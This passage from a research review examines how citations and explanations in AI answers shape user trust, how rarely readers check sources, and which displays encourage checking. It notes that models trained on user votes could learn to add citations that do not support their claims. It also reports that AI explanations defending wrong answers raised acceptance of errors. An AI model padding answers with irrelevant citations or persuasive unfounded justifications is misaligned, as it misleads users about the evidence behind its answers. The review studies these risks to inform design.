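where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites one of them five times and the others once each, it has eight citations, but its diversity falls to about 1.5. At a fixed level of diversity, a higher count largely means citing the same sources again. The researchers may therefore have disliked repetition, while Search Arena's users liked seeing more sources. Both could be true of the same person.

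An additional source usually raises both measures. If an answer leads by one standard deviation on each, the two effects add up to a loss of about 2 points in SciArena and a gain of about 5 in ResearchQA. So the overall effect of more sources is inconsistent even across Hou and colleagues' two datasets.

Expertise may explain some of the remaining difference. A researcher is more likely to recognise a cited paper and know whether it belongs there, and may see a sentence with four references as padding. The tasks differed too. Search Arena's users judged answers to their own questions, which could be about anything, including shopping and the news. In Hou and colleagues' datasets, the judges worked on scientific questions and had access to the sources.

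Neither study can separate these explanations, because neither added or removed citations while leaving the text unchanged. The ResearchQA comparisons were also all between the same two models, and the analysis doesn't adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model made more reference errors and also wrote worse answers, the judges may have been reacting to the writing.

Li and Aral did change the references while keeping the text fixed, so their experiment is better evidence that citations themselves can raise trust, at least among the general public. The same experiment with researchers would show whether expertise protects against the effect.

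Developers use votes like these to train models. If people reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, a model could learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

### How often readers check sources

Readers can open a source to find out whether it supports an answer, but most don't. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10 percent. A check meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Although 42 percent of the people who saw citations checked at least once, few did so routinely.

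More citations led to more checking. Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 58 percent checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one. Some of the difference could be accidental, since the mouse is more likely to pass over a link when there are five.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious. Seeing an unhelpful source could also lower trust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose what to check. But participants who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers noticeably less. They may not have realised the link was irrelevant, or may have treated it as a single mistake.

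*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems. Participants hovered over about 22 percent of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12 percent, the highest rates of any system. The students were told to judge whether the answers were accurate, so people using these systems for their own purposes may check even less. Satisfaction was nevertheless mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve people are too few for a reliable ranking of the systems.

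People describe themselves as more careful than the experiments suggest. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, about 95 percent said they verify answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. This is consistent with the low rates in the experiments, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they sometimes check. The survey also counted other methods as verification, such as running a separate search or asking a friend.

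Data from ordinary web searches also suggest that people open fewer pages when they have an AI answer. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite a July 2025 Pew analysis in which people clicked on a traditional search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. Aral and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer settles, in which case people would have clicked less anyway.

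### Displays that encourage checking

How a product displays its sources affects how often people look at them. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with help from an AI system. Each person saw one of four displays. A collapsible list hid the source details behind a button, hover cards showed them when the mouse passed over a citation, a footer listed them below the answer, and a sidebar placed them next to the sentences that cited them.

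| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover cards | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times they hovered over source details | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times they opened a source to read | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total reading time, in seconds | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |

The sidebar led to the most hovering, but people opened sources most often with the collapsible list. The list showed so little that people may have had to click to find out what a source was. They opened sources less often with hover cards, perhaps because a preview was enough. Making sources easy to glance at can reduce how much people read them.

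These rates are too high to apply to everyday use because the task required everyone to cite at least four sources. Even with that requirement, average reading time was at most just over a minute, in sessions that typically lasted 23 minutes.

The displays got people to look at more sources but had no clear effect on their trust. The sidebar seemed to help people use sources when there were many. As the number of citations in the AI's answers rose, essays by people with the sidebar scored better for combining sources and relying on facts, relative to essays by people with the collapsible list. With few citations, the sidebar group scored worse. A language model marked the essays, so the scores may partly reflect its biases.

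#### Passages work better than explanations

A product can reduce the effort of opening a long document by showing readers only the relevant part or by having an AI explain it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches with 162 people who checked 15 AI answers about three science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

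| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement, in seconds | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy was similar across the groups, but the errors differed greatly. The accuracy and acceptance figures imply that people with explanations accepted about 59 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 26 percent for people with the full article and about 19 percent for people with passages. People with explanations still scored nearly as well overall because they accepted nearly all the correct answers.

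The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. A model told to argue for and against an answer might have caused fewer mistakes. But the result shows a risk of using explanations as a substitute for sources. The explanations increased trust in the AI that had written the answers, even though they contained no evidence that it was reliable.

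People who saw passages also wrongly rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers, compared with about 9 percent for people with the full article, probably because the passages sometimes left out needed evidence. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were right most often, though their lead over the passages group could be due to chance. A product could show the passage first and link to the full document.

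Other research suggests that keeping the evidence close to the answer helps. Warren and colleagues describe earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence when they could open it inside the answer, for example with a dropdown button. They also report a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which checking sources helped people judge when to rely on an AI's answer but didn't stop them from relying on it too much. In Warren and colleagues' own interviews, people liked seeing the exact excerpt behind a claim, though some admitted they might not open a source if they were in a hurry.

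### Separating use from display

Checking a source doesn't reveal whether the model used it, and very few experiments have tested whether that matters to people.

Lind and colleagues came closest to comparing input that influenced a decision with input that did not, because students who spoke after the decision could not have influenced it. But those students could see that it was too late, so their experience differed from that of the students who spoke beforehand. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, no citation had influenced any answer, so there were no influential citations for comparison. Li and Aral varied whether references were valid, but even a valid reference may not have influenced the answer.

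Researchers could now run a more direct test by altering retrieved documents and rerunning a model to see which answers depended on a cited document. They could then match answers that did and didn't depend on one for accuracy, length and number of citations. Readers who see only the answers should trust both kinds about equally, since they can't see the difference. The researchers would therefore have to tell some readers truthfully whether the model had used the document. If trust falls when people learn that it hadn't, part of their trust had depended on a false belief about where the answer came from.

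The same design would work for a benefits assessment, if only some applicants learned which of their answers had counted.

Such experiments may need to be large. If each person rated one answer on Ding and colleagues' scale, detecting a difference as small as the 0.13 points for random citations would take more than 5,000 people per group.
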